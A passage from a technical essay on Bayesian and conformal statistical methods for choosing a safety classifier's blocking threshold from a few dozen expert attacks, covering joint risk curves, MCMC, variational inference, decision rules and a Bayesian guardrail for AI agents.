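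Treating the five posteriors as independent would be worse. Drawing a miss rate separately for each threshold would produce an impossible combination, with 0.3 acceptable and 0.2 unacceptable, in about 6% of draws (0.791 × 0.074). Independence is easier to defend when the items don't share runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Beta arithmetic for each prompt in a benchmark, then combines the results into a distribution for the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a limit. It assumes independence between prompts as a practical starting point and leaves modelling related prompts to future work.

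When every setting has its own runs, separate estimates can also come out in the wrong order. Suppose there is one miss in eight attacks under a lockout after three attempts, but none in eight under a looser lockout after five. *Isotonic regression*, the standard fix, averages neighbouring estimates that are out of order, which would give both settings a miss rate of about 6%. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) applies it to the posterior mean for each dose. This makes the best estimates consistent with each other but doesn't give their joint uncertainty.

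### One curve for all the thresholds

A joint posterior starts from a prior over whole curves. The curve fitted earlier to the worked example will do:

θ(t) = c × (t/0.5)ᵏ

Here c is the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 and k sets how fast it falls below that. (This k is not the number of misses.) Seven attacks scored below 0.5 and 33 scored at or above it, so the likelihood is proportional to

c⁷(1 − c)³³ × (0.4ᵏ − 0.2ᵏ)(0.6ᵏ − 0.4ᵏ)(0.8ᵏ − 0.6ᵏ)²(1 − 0.8ᵏ)³

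The factors after the multiplication sign come from the four bands of scores in which the seven attacks fell. With uniform priors for c between 0 and 1 and for k between 0 and 10, the posterior for c is Beta(8, 34), as before. The posterior for k has no such formula, but we can calculate the likelihood at evenly spaced values of k and divide each result by their total.

| Threshold | Within the limit, separate posteriors | Within the limit, joint curve | Highest acceptable, separate posteriors | Highest acceptable, joint curve |
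|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.987 | over 0.999 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.135 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.791 | 0.934 | 0.399 | 0.417 |
| 0.4 | 0.392 | 0.517 | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The most probable boundary has moved from 0.3 to 0.4. More importantly, a decision-maker who requires a 95% probability could approve only 0.1 with the separate posteriors but can approve 0.2 with the joint one. Both columns use the same 40 attacks, so the change comes partly from removing the inconsistent priors and partly from assuming that the miss rate falls smoothly towards zero. Nobody has tested that assumption for this classifier, so the developer should choose the curve, the risk limit and the required confidence before seeing the results.

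With a logistic curve, the developer can put the boundary itself into the formula. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe how to do this for doses. For a miss rate p, logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), and the logistic curve is a straight line on this scale. Let γ be the threshold at which the miss rate is exactly 10%, and ρ the miss rate at a threshold of 0.1. Those two points fix the line, whose slope is

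(logit(0.1) − logit(ρ)) / (γ − 0.1)

For example, if ρ is 1% and γ is 0.4, the miss rate at a setting of 0.3 is 4.8%. The developer puts a prior on ρ and γ, which are easier to think about than a slope and an intercept. The posterior for γ is then the posterior over settings on a continuous scale.

Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the cancer drug R115777 that began in 1999. The doctors allowed doses from 60 to 600 mg per square metre of body surface and looked for the dose at which a third of patients would have serious side effects. After 33 patients, the posterior median for that dose was 328, with a 95% interval from 160.5 to 536.1, which still covered 70% of the allowed range. Each patient provides less information than each attack in the worked example, because a patient receives only one dose, while an attack's classifier score shows what would happen at every threshold. Still,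 fitting a two-parameter curve to a few dozen yes-or-no results can leave the boundary very uncertain.

Lee avoids a fixed formula by building the curve from 200 small decision trees, each of which adds a few steps. The data are severity scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes. One version draws curves from the posterior that may fall in places, then replaces each with the nearest curve that never falls. The other version draws only curves that never fall. In both versions, each draw gives one maximum tolerated dose, and the doses from all the draws form its posterior.

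In simulated trials of up to 45 patients, the tree methods had the lowest average error on four of seven dose curves, all nonlinear. Methods with a fixed formula did better on the other three. Lee also proves that the posterior converges to the true dose as data accumulate, if the trial keeps sampling every part of the range. The simulated trials never lowered the dose, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A developer who tests only the most promising thresholds would also lose that guarantee.

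### When runs are scarce but the likelihood is cheap

Having few runs is a different problem from having a likelihood that is slow to compute, and the worked example has only the first. To calculate the likelihood of another pair of values for c and k, a computer substitutes them into the formula and reuses the same 40 attacks. This takes microseconds and no expert time, so the developer can do millions of these calculations. The extra calculations remove the error in computing the posterior, but they can't make it narrower because they add no data.

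A grid is enough for one or two parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, a two-parameter curve needs 10,000 likelihood calculations, but a six-parameter model would need a trillion. Importance sampling, which Bowyer and colleagues use where no exact formula exists, avoids the grid by drawing many curves from the prior and weighting each by its likelihood. The weighted curves then represent the posterior. The method becomes inefficient when the posterior occupies a tiny part of the prior, because nearly all the draws then have almost no weight.

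Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead moves through the possible curves in small random steps. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, the program starts from any curve and proposes a small random change. If the new curve has a higher posterior density, the program accepts it. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one, and if it refuses, it counts the old curve again. For example, with c = 17.5% and k = 2.5, suppose the program proposes raising c to 25%. The density changes by a factor of

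(0.25/0.175)⁷ × (0.75/0.825)³³ = 0.52

so the program accepts 52% of the time. It needs only the ratio of two densities, not the total over all curves, which is usually the hard part of Bayes' rule.

In the long run, the program visits each region of curves in proportion to its posterior probability. The developer discards the early draws, which depend on the starting point, and finds the highest acceptable threshold for each remaining draw. A draw with c = 15% and k = 3 has a miss rate of 7.7% at 0.4 and 15% at 0.5, so it counts towards 0.4. A draw with c = 25% and k = 2 has a miss rate of 9% at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4, so it counts towards 0.3. The share of draws that count towards a threshold estimates the posterior probability that it is the highest acceptable one.

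Dose-finding models with more parameters routinely need this approach. *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) computes its posterior with JAGS, a standard MCMC program, because the posterior has no exact formula. Counting draws then gives the probabilities that a dose is too low, on target or too high. Because successive draws resemble each other, MCMC may take tens of thousands of likelihood calculations.

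### When the likelihood itself is expensive

MCMC is impractical when each of its tens of thousands of calculations takes minutes. Suppose a developer wants to choose a limit on failed attempts and builds a simulation of attackers who learn from each refusal. The simulation's three unknown parameters are the attackers' skill, persistence and speed of learning. The developer has to run the simulation many times to find how probable the observed attacks are for one combination of the three. If that takes ten minutes, 50,000 steps of MCMC would take almost a year.

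Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo (VBMC) is a method for this case. Acerbi (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo*, designed it to compute a posterior from a few hundred likelihood calculations. Let x be the unknown parameters and D the observed results. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | D) = p(D | x) p(x) / Z

where Z is the total of the numerator over all values of x. The program works with the logarithm of the numerator:

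f(x) = log p(D | x) + log p(x)

It first calculates f at a starting guess and nine random combinations from a range the user considers plausible. It then fits a Gaussian process to the results as a surrogate for f, much as in Bayesian optimisation. Far from the data, the surrogate curves downwards in every direction. Otherwise, the implied probability might not fall towards zero, and its total could be infinite.

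The surrogate is not yet a usable posterior, because Z is unknown and the program can't draw samples from the surrogate directly. The program therefore fits a second approximation, q, which is a weighted mixture of normal distributions. It adjusts the mixture to maximise

ELBO(q) = E_q[f(x)] + H(q)

E_q[f(x)] is the average of f under q, which is high when q puts its weight where the posterior is high. H(q) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out q is. Without the entropy term, the best q would be a spike at the single best-fitting combination. The sum equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the true posterior, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Maximising the sum, which is the "variational" part of the method, therefore makes the mismatch as small as the mixture allows.

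Estimating the average of f would normally take many more likelihood calculations. *Bayesian quadrature* avoids them by averaging the surrogate instead. Because the surrogate is a Gaussian process and q is a mixture of normal distributions, an exact formula gives both the average and the uncertainty about it.

The program then chooses where to calculate f next. It picks five combinations one at a time, each at the highest point of

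a(x) = V(x) q(x) exp(f̄(x))

where V(x) is the surrogate's variance and f̄(x) its prediction. The new points are therefore in places where the surrogate is uncertain and the posterior is probably high. An optimiser would look only for a better peak, but VBMC also has to learn how quickly the probability falls away around it. The program adds the five results, refits the surrogate and the mixture, and repeats until the answer has been stable for about eight rounds or the budget runs out.

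In *PyVBMC*, Huggins, Li and colleagues (2023) show a two-parameter example that finished after 80 calculations, ten at the start and then 14 rounds of five. They recommend the method for models with up to roughly 10 to 15 parameters when each calculation takes more than about a second.

Acerbi tested VBMC on 15 artificial posteriors with 2 to 10 parameters. Some had several peaks, some had heavy tails, and some were a hundred times longer in one direction than in the others. The budget was 50 × (D + 2) calculations for D parameters, or 200 for two and 600 for ten. Several rival methods reached the right answer faster with two parameters, but only VBMC remained reliable across the set as the number of parameters grew. On a seven-parameter neuron model with recordings from two real cells, VBMC was the only method tested that gave a usable posterior within 450 calculations.

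### Noisy likelihoods

A simulation usually gives only a noisy estimate of the likelihood, because each batch of simulated attacks comes out differently. One way to get an estimate is inverse binomial sampling. For each real result, the program runs the simulation until it produces the same result. If this takes K tries, the estimate of the log-likelihood is

−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

A match on the first try gives an estimate of 0, and a match on the fourth gives −1.83. A single estimate is rough, but the estimates are exactly right on average, so the program can repeat the process and take the mean.

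The original VBMC performs poorly with this noise. It picks the points where the surrogate is most uncertain, but a noisy calculation there may add little information. For the noisy version, Acerbi replaced this rule, called uncertainty sampling, with one that estimates how much a new calculation would reduce uncertainty across the whole posterior. On nine problems with 3 to 9 parameters, and with the budget set by the same formula, the new rule gave good posteriors while uncertainty sampling was unusable. Acerbi advises keeping the standard deviation of the noise in the log-likelihood below about 3, although results were still acceptable up to about 7 on some problems.

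Meeting that requirement can still take a great deal of computing. One of the nine problems was a model of how rats compare sounds, with nine parameters and 10,000 trials of real data. Acerbi averaged 500 repeats of inverse binomial sampling for each likelihood estimate, so each estimate took at least five million simulated trials, and the budget of 550 estimates took at least 2.75 billion. This is feasible because the simulated rat takes almost no time to make a choice, but it would not be feasible for a simulation in which AI agents carry out long attacks.

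### Why a few hundred is too many for safety tests

A developer can easily mistake a likelihood calculation for an evaluation run, since papers on these methods call both "evaluations". VBMC reduces the number of likelihood calculations needed on results the developer already has, but the developer still has to run just as many attacks to learn about the safeguard.

If every calculation required a new safety test of 40 expert attacks, the initial ten calculations would take 400 attacks, or 800 expert-days. The full budget of calculations for two parameters would take 8,000 attacks, or 16,000 expert-days. Even with one attack per calculation, the full budget would take 400 expert-days, five times what the worked example allows.

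There is also a conceptual problem, because a safety test gives the number of misses at one setting, not the posterior probability of that setting. A developer could define a loss from misses and false blocks and give the program the negative loss as though it were a log posterior. The width of the resulting distribution over settings would then depend on the units of the loss. Near the best setting, doubling the loss would roughly halve the variance, even without another test. To get a meaningful posterior over settings, the developer has to model how the misses arise and compute the posterior for that model.

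The worked example doesn't need VBMC, because a grid computes the two-parameter curve accurately enough in a fraction of a second. VBMC becomes useful if the model of attackers is a slow simulation, which the developer would then fit to the 40 expert attacks.

### Likelihood-free inference

When a simulation has no formula for the likelihood, the developer can also compare simulated results with real ones. The simplest method draws a miss rate from the prior, simulates 40 attacks and keeps the miss rate only if the simulated test has as many misses as the real one. With a uniform prior and two real misses, the kept values follow exactly the Beta(3, 39) posterior. Under that prior, every count from 0 to 40 is equally likely, so the program keeps one draw in 41 on average and needs about 41,000 simulated tests to collect 1,000.

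Matching more detail is harder. With the joint curve above, only about one simulated test in 4,000 has the same number of attacks in all six score bands as the real data. Approximate Bayesian computation therefore accepts near matches or compares a few summary figures, which makes the posterior somewhat less accurate. Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated tests to estimate the posterior from test results. All these methods replace expert attacks with simulated ones in the calculation, so a mistake in the simulation carries over into the posterior.

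### Reusing the work of an optimiser

A developer who has searched for the best-fitting curve has already calculated the likelihood at many points, but most programs discard these values. *Fast post-process Bayesian inference with Variational Sparse Bayesian Quadrature*, by Li, Clarté and colleagues (2023), describes how to turn them into a posterior without calculating the likelihood again. They fit a surrogate to the saved values, reduce the influence of points where the probability is very low, then fit a mixture of normal distributions as in VBMC. They report good approximations on artificial problems and on models from neuroscience.

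The method needs points from every important part of the posterior, and an optimiser may have searched around only one peak. In their tests, Li and colleagues used 3,000 calculations per parameter, spread over several searches. The saved values must also be likelihoods or posterior densities. A record of losses at different blocking thresholds has the conceptual problem described above, however many values it contains.

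### Checking the result

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the real data. The program draws curves from the posterior, simulates 40 attacks from each and compares the simulated tests with the real one on features that matter. Suppose eight experts each wrote five of the attacks, and four of the seven misses at a threshold of 0.5 came from the same expert. If attacks were independent, some expert would account for four or more of the seven misses in only 1.4% of tests. The developer should then suspect that this expert had found a particular weakness, and use a model that allows for differences between experts.

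Predictive checks are less useful for choosing between curves when runs are few. The two curves from earlier fit the 40 attacks almost equally well, so both would pass. It is better to report the posterior under each curve and see whether the decision changes.

Simulation-based calibration tests the computation instead of the model. The developer draws a miss rate from the prior, simulates a test, computes the posterior from the simulated results and records where the true miss rate ranks among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true miss rate ranks near either end too often, the computed posteriors are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of coverage are similar, but record whether an interval contains the true value. Simulation-based calibration takes little computing time for the worked example, but with a slow simulation it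 may take longer than the original analysis, because the developer has to compute a posterior for every simulated test.

The developer should also start the program from several different points. If MCMC runs from distant starting points give different distributions, at least one of them hasn't yet covered the posterior. VBMC warns the user when it stops before reaching a stable answer, but Acerbi cautions that a failed run can still return a largely incorrect posterior, and recommends predictive checks and comparing several runs. Even runs that agree can all have missed the same separate peak. With only two parameters, the developer can find out whether they did by comparing the result with a fine grid over the whole range.

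## Turning a posterior into one threshold

After 40 attacks, the posterior gives each of the five thresholds a probability of keeping the miss rate within 10%, from 99% at a threshold of 0.1 down to 5% at 0.5. The system can use only one threshold, so the developer needs a decision rule, a fixed way to choose a threshold from the posterior. Three common rules are to minimise the expected loss, to require a stated confidence that the risk limit is met, and to guard against the worst hypothesis that is still plausible. The probabilities below come from the five separate posteriors with uniform priors unless the text mentions the joint curve.

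### The lowest expected cost

The usual rule in decision theory puts a cost on each kind of error and picks the threshold with the lowest average cost under the posterior. Let π be the share of exchanges that are attacks, C the cost of a missed attack measured in false blocks, and f(t) the false-block rate at threshold t. The expected cost per exchange is

cost(t) = π × C × E[θ(t) | data] + (1 − π) × f(t)

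where E[θ(t) | data] is the posterior mean of the miss rate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, and missing it is as bad as 5,000 false blocks. The table gives the cost of 10,000 exchanges, first with the observed miss rate in the formula and then with the posterior mean.

| Threshold | Cost with the observed miss rate | Cost with the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 919 |
| 0.2 | 425 | 538 |
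| 0.3 | 400 | 507 |
| 0.4 | 580 | 675 |
| 0.5 | 925 | 1,002 |

Both columns are lowest at 0.3, so using the posterior doesn't change the threshold. This is because the loss is linear in the miss rate. An extra percentage point adds the same loss whether it raises the rate from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 21%. The average loss therefore depends only on the average miss rate, not on the width of the posterior.

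The posterior mean differs from the observed rate, but by a similar amount at every threshold. With a uniform prior it is (k + 1)/42 after k misses, so each extra miss raises it by 1/42, compared with 1/40 for the observed rate. This slightly shifts the points at which the best threshold changes. With observed rates, 0.3 is the best choice if a miss is as bad as 1,400 to 6,000 false blocks, and with posterior means the range is 1,470 to 6,300. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 6,100 false blocks would therefore choose 0.2 using observed rates and 0.3 using posterior means, but the choice would matter little because the two thresholds are nearly tied at that point.

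The assumed shape of the risk curve matters more in this example. Under the joint curve, the posterior means at 0.2 and 0.3 are about 2.0% and 5.0%, and the two thresholds tie at about 401 false blocks. Under the best-fitting version of the same curve, 0.2 is slightly better.

With many runs, the best fit and the posterior can also lead to the same decision, because the posterior narrows around the observed rate. If the classifier had missed 200 of 4,000 attacks at a threshold of 0.3, that threshold would almost certainly be within the limit. But at 0.4 it would have missed 400, exactly 10%, and the probability of being within the limit would be only 49%. The best-fit rule would still approve 0.4 at that miss rate, however many attacks the developer ran.

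### When the spread matters

Suppose a regulator imposes a fixed penalty whenever the true miss rate is above 10%, and the only other loss is from false blocks. The penalty is equivalent to 2,000 false blocks per 10,000 exchanges. A developer who treats the observed rates as exact expects no penalty at a threshold of 0.4 and picks it, expecting a loss of only 80 false blocks. But the posterior probability of breaking the limit at 0.4 is 61%, which adds 1,216 to the expected loss. The threshold with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is 0.2, with an expected penalty of 148 and 300 false blocks.

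The posterior's spread also matters when harm isn't proportional to the miss rate. Suppose an attacker needs two separate answers to do damage, and each gets through independently with probability θ. The attacker then succeeds with probability θ². The average of θ² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so uncertainty raises the expected harm. At a threshold of 0.3, the attacker's chance of success is 0.25% using the observed miss rate but 0.66% using the posterior. If one such pair of requests arrives per 10,000 exchanges, and a successful attack does as much damage as 60,000 false blocks, we would choose 0.3 using the observed rates but 0.2 using the posterior.

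Uncertainty can also lower the expected harm. If one success in ten independent attempts is enough, the attacker's chance is 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. At a threshold of 0.3 this chance is 52% if we substitute the posterior mean, but 49% if we average over the whole posterior. A developer can therefore not assume that accounting for uncertainty always favours a stricter threshold. (The observed rate of 5% gives 40%, which is lower because the posterior mean is above the observed rate.)

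The value of further testing also depends on the spread. A developer who treats 2.5% as the true miss rate at 0.2 has no reason to run more attacks. Under the posterior, there is a 93% probability that 0.2 is within the limit, and five more blocked attacks would raise it to just over 95%. The probability of blocking all five is 79%, so ten expert-days of work would give the developer a good chance of justifying 0.2 instead of 0.1 at 95% confidence. This would prevent 5,000 false blocks in every 100,000 harmless exchanges.

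### The least restrictive threshold at a required confidence

A decision-maker who can't put a price on a missed attack can state a risk limit α and a required confidence γ instead. The developer then chooses

t* = the highest t for which P(θ(t) ≤ α | data) ≥ γ

For the 10% limit, the rule gives a threshold of 0.2 at 90% confidence and 0.1 at 95%. With the joint curve, it gives 0.3 and 0.2, so assuming a smooth curve raises the threshold by 0.1, as much as lowering the required confidence from 95% to 90% does.

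This rule is easy to audit because the decision-maker has to defend only two numbers. But it considers only whether the miss rate is above the limit, so it treats a rate of 11% as being as bad as one of 40%. It also ignores how many more harmless exchanges are blocked to gain extra confidence. Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of meeting the limit by six percentage points and blocks another 5% of all harmless exchanges, but the rule would require the same move even if it blocked half of them. It is sensible for the decision-maker to consider this tradeoff when choosing γ, before the runs.

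### The worst hypothesis that is still plausible

A more cautious approach considers each hypothesis about the system separately and protects against the most dangerous one that is still plausible given the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects it if the possible risk is too high. If the guardrail averaged risk over the posterior, it could approve a harmful action when the correct hypothesis had little weight. Using the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis avoids this, but it lets every implausible hypothesis block actions, so the method first removes hypotheses that have too little support.

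Let q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … be the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses, from most to least probable. The method keeps hypothesis n if

qₙ ≥ α′ × (q₁ + … + qₙ)

where α′ is a small number chosen in advance (the paper writes α, which here stands for the risk limit). The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it has kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if α′ is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ.

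The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. The reciprocal of that hypothesis's posterior probability then never rises on average as data arrive, so the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true hypothesis is kept as long as its posterior stays above that level. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so it also covers an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

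To apply this to the worked example, suppose the true miss rate at any threshold is 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, with equal prior probabilities. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α′ must be just below 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%.

| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Highest miss rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.2% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 43.7% | 43.7% | 10.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 15% |
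| 0.3 | 10.3% | 53.8% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 1.3% | 20% |

Only 0.1 stays within the limit, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 also fail. But this result depends on the list of hypotheses. If the list contains every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, each with a prior of 1%, α′ has to be below 0.05%. The hypothesis of a 15% miss rate then survives even at a threshold of 0.1, so the rule approves no threshold. A finer list describes the possibilities better but gives each hypothesis less prior probability, so the guarantee requires a smaller α′.

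Bengio and colleagues also give two simpler bounds. The first is the highest product of a hypothesis's posterior probability and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. At a threshold of 0.1 in the five-hypothesis example, this gives an upper bound of 82% on the miss rate, which is too high to show that a 10% limit is met. The second, for independent data, is the probability of harm under the hypothesis with the highest product. This is eventually at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem gives no number of observations by which this happens. With 40 attacks, the second bound would allow a threshold of 0.4, because the product is slightly higher for a miss rate of 10% (0.043) than for 15% (0.042).

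In a toy experiment, they tested these guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions, for up to 25 steps. The reward from each action depended on its known features and on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which made 1,024 hypotheses. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the episode. This imitated a conflict between what a user wants and what is safe. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, a guardrail with α′ close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α′ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

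A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses requires an α′ below about 1 in 20,000, which is so low that the guardrail blocks nearly everything. For large values of α′, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. When the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per action, many agents died even if it was given the true hypothesis, because 25 actions at that risk carry a 93% risk in total.

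The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. In the five-hypothesis example, a true miss rate of 7% would break that assumption. Even when the true hypothesis is on the list, nobody can check α′ against its prior without knowing which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to allow for errors when a neural network approximates the posterior. The approach makes most sense when the hypotheses are few and distinct, for example that attackers know of a particular jailbreak or that they don't. For a miss rate that could take any value, a required confidence is easier to justify.

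### Four thresholds from one set of runs

The table compares these rules with the best fit on the grid and conformal risk control, the two methods from earlier sections that use no posterior.

| Method | Threshold chosen | Posterior probability of meeting the limit | False blocks per 100,000 harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.4 | 39% | 800 |
| Conformal risk control | 0.3 | 79% | 1,500 |
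| Lowest expected cost, a miss costing 5,000 false blocks | 0.3 | 79% | 1,500 |
| Posterior, 90% confidence | 0.2 | 93% | 3,000 |
| Posterior, 95% confidence | 0.1 | 99% | 8,000 |
| Worst plausible of five hypotheses | 0.1 | 99% | 8,000 |

The number of false blocks varies tenfold across the table, although every method used the same 40 attacks. Conformal risk control and minimizing expected cost give the same threshold, 0.3, only because of the costs in the example. If a miss were as bad as 10,000 false blocks, minimizing expected cost would give 0.2.

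### A bound without a prior on the miss rate

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) shows how conformal risk control and the required-confidence rule are related. It starts from the losses in the n calibration runs, sorted from lowest to highest, and the largest possible loss B. Each observed loss has a level, the share of all possible runs with a loss no higher than that. The levels are unknown, but they cut the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. If the runs are independent and the losses vary continuously, the gap sizes follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which treats every way of dividing the range as equally likely. This holds whatever the distribution of the losses.

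Within a gap, no loss can be higher than the observed loss at the upper end of the gap. In the last gap, no loss can exceed B. The expected loss is therefore at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B

where the U's are the sizes of the gaps and the ℓ's are the sorted losses. (The bound also holds for losses with only a few possible values, though it is then more cautious.) Each gap has an average size of 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the sum of the observed losses plus B, divided by n + 1. Conformal risk control compares exactly this number with the limit. It is therefore the special case that uses only the mean of L⁺ and ignores its spread. Snell and Griffiths propose using the whole distribution and choosing the least restrictive setting for which P(L⁺ ≤ α) reaches the required confidence.

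In the worked example, every loss is 0 or 1. With k misses, L⁺ is the total size of k + 1 of the 41 gaps, one for each miss and one for B, and this total follows a Beta(k + 1, 40 − k) distribution. By the same counting argument that gave the posterior probabilities,

P(L⁺ ≤ 0.1) = P(Bin(40, 0.1) ≥ k + 1) = 1 − P(Bin(40, 0.1) ≤ k)

The last term is the exact p-value from learn-then-test, so the bound is one minus the p-value. It comes to 0.985, 0.920, 0.777, 0.371 and 0.042 for the five thresholds. The uniform prior gives slightly higher probabilities because it has the same effect as one extra blocked attack. At 90% and 95% confidence, the bound and the uniform prior lead to the same thresholds, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

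Snell and Griffiths tested the rule in 10,000 simulated trials, each with only ten calibration runs, a risk limit of 40% and a required confidence of 95%. Conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 20.92% of trials, although its average risk was 34%. Their rule exceeded the limit in 0.11% of trials, far below the 5% allowed, and its average risk was only 18%, so with ten runs it was much more cautious than it needed to be.

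The experiment on MS-COCO, a set of photographs, had 10,000 trials with 1,000 calibration images each. A model had to list the objects in each photograph, and the goal was to limit the share of objects it left out without making the lists too long.

| Method | Trials over the limit | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |
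| Snell and Griffiths, 95% confidence | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The new rule came close to its 5% target, and its lists were only slightly longer than those from conformal risk control. The comparison with risk-controlling prediction sets is less informative because the experiment used the Hoeffding bound, which Bates and colleagues offered only as an illustration. A tighter bound would probably have closed much of the gap.

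The paper's bound can fail for ordinary priors on the miss rate, although the paper presents it as valid for any prior that is consistent with the calibration data. For example, a developer with a Beta(5, 15) prior expects one attack in four to get through. After 40 blocked attacks, this developer's posterior probability of being within the limit is 72%, below the 98.5% from the bound. The two figures differ because the proof keeps the same Dirichlet distribution for the gaps whatever losses the runs produce, whereas this developer would attribute the clean result partly to luck.

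The bound has a better justification in frequentist statistics. For yes-or-no losses, the exact p-value guarantees it. For graded losses, the same weighted sum appears in a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 but could not prove valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in July 2026 in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, stress that the proof requires independent observations. They also show that slightly better tests exist, but these don't yet give a generally shorter interval.

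This result is useful to a developer who scores each miss by how much dangerous detail it contains. Suppose two of the 40 attacks got through at a threshold of 0.3, but each revealed only half of what the attacker wanted, so each counts as a loss of 0.5. The probability that L⁺ is at most 10% then rises from 0.777 to 0.943, which is enough for 90% confidence. The Hoeffding bound would not give that confidence even if all 40 attacks were blocked. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software that calculates such intervals in under a millisecond.

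### A follow-up with a wrong prior

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) treats the threshold explicitly as a decision. Wu and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the average size of a model's set of possible answers, provided the error rate stays within a limit with a required confidence, which they check with L⁺. They prove that if a looser threshold always gives a larger set, the best choice is the tightest threshold that meets this condition, as in Snell and Griffiths. In the worked example, the false-block rate likewise falls steadily as the threshold rises, so once the decision-maker has set the limit and the confidence, there is nothing left to optimise.

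They also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They predicted how far the disease would progress in 442 people with diabetes, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 80% of the time. Over 50 random splits of the data, ordinary Bayesian intervals contained it 78.5% of the time with a reasonable prior, but only 49.2% with a prior that was far too confident. Their method reached 80.0% with the bad prior because it adjusts the intervals using separate calibration data.

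This is good evidence for checking a Bayesian model against fresh data, but weaker evidence that the method delivers the promised confidence, which was at least 80% coverage in at least 80% of splits. With about 77 calibration cases, a method that did this should average 83% coverage or more. An average of 80% suggests that roughly half the splits fell short, as one would expect if the method guaranteed only average coverage.

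### What a guarantee should mean

The required-confidence rule and learn-then-test can both give 95% confidence, but only the required-confidence rule's 95% is about the particular threshold chosen. Snell and Griffiths favour that kind of claim. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who gives the example of an astronaut bound for Mars who wants to know whether this spacecraft will work, not how an imaginary fleet would perform on average.

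Frequentists reply that a probability for this spacecraft is only as reliable as the prior behind it. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a posterior by itself is only a weighted collection of models. They would judge a prior by how often its intervals contain the truth over many datasets, on average or in the worst case. Their argument is mainly about neural networks with more parameters than data, where the prior strongly influences the result. With few parameters and plenty of data, posterior intervals usually have about the right long-run coverage anyway, but the worked example has few parameters and little data.

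For scores of 0, ½ or 1, Abraham calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals under 3,321 different distributions. With 30 observations, the coverage of Gaffke's interval never fell below 95.4%. Bayesian intervals from a standard prior were 13% shorter on average, but for at least one distribution their coverage was essentially zero.

Regulators have tended to want both. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration must explicitly control their long-run error rates, even when their design is Bayesian.

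With a uniform prior, a single threshold and a 10% limit, the posterior and the exact test differ little. The posterior reaches 95% after 28 blocked attacks, and the exact test after 29. A developer who stopped at 28 would approve a threshold with a true miss rate just above 10% in 5.2% of tests, instead of the promised 5%. The untested shape of the joint curve is a bigger concern. The developer can check how much the shape matters by simulating many tests of 40 attacks on each of several plausible risk curves with other shapes, and counting how often the rule approves a threshold that misses more than 10% of attacks.

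## Choosing a prior when data are few

At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier missed 1 of 40 attacks. With a uniform prior, the probability that its true miss rate is within the 10% limit is 0.926, so a decision-maker who requires 95% confidence must reject this threshold. Other reasonable priors give different results from the same 40 attacks.

| Prior | Probability at 0.1 (no misses) | Probability at 0.2 (one miss) |
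|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.987 | 0.926 |
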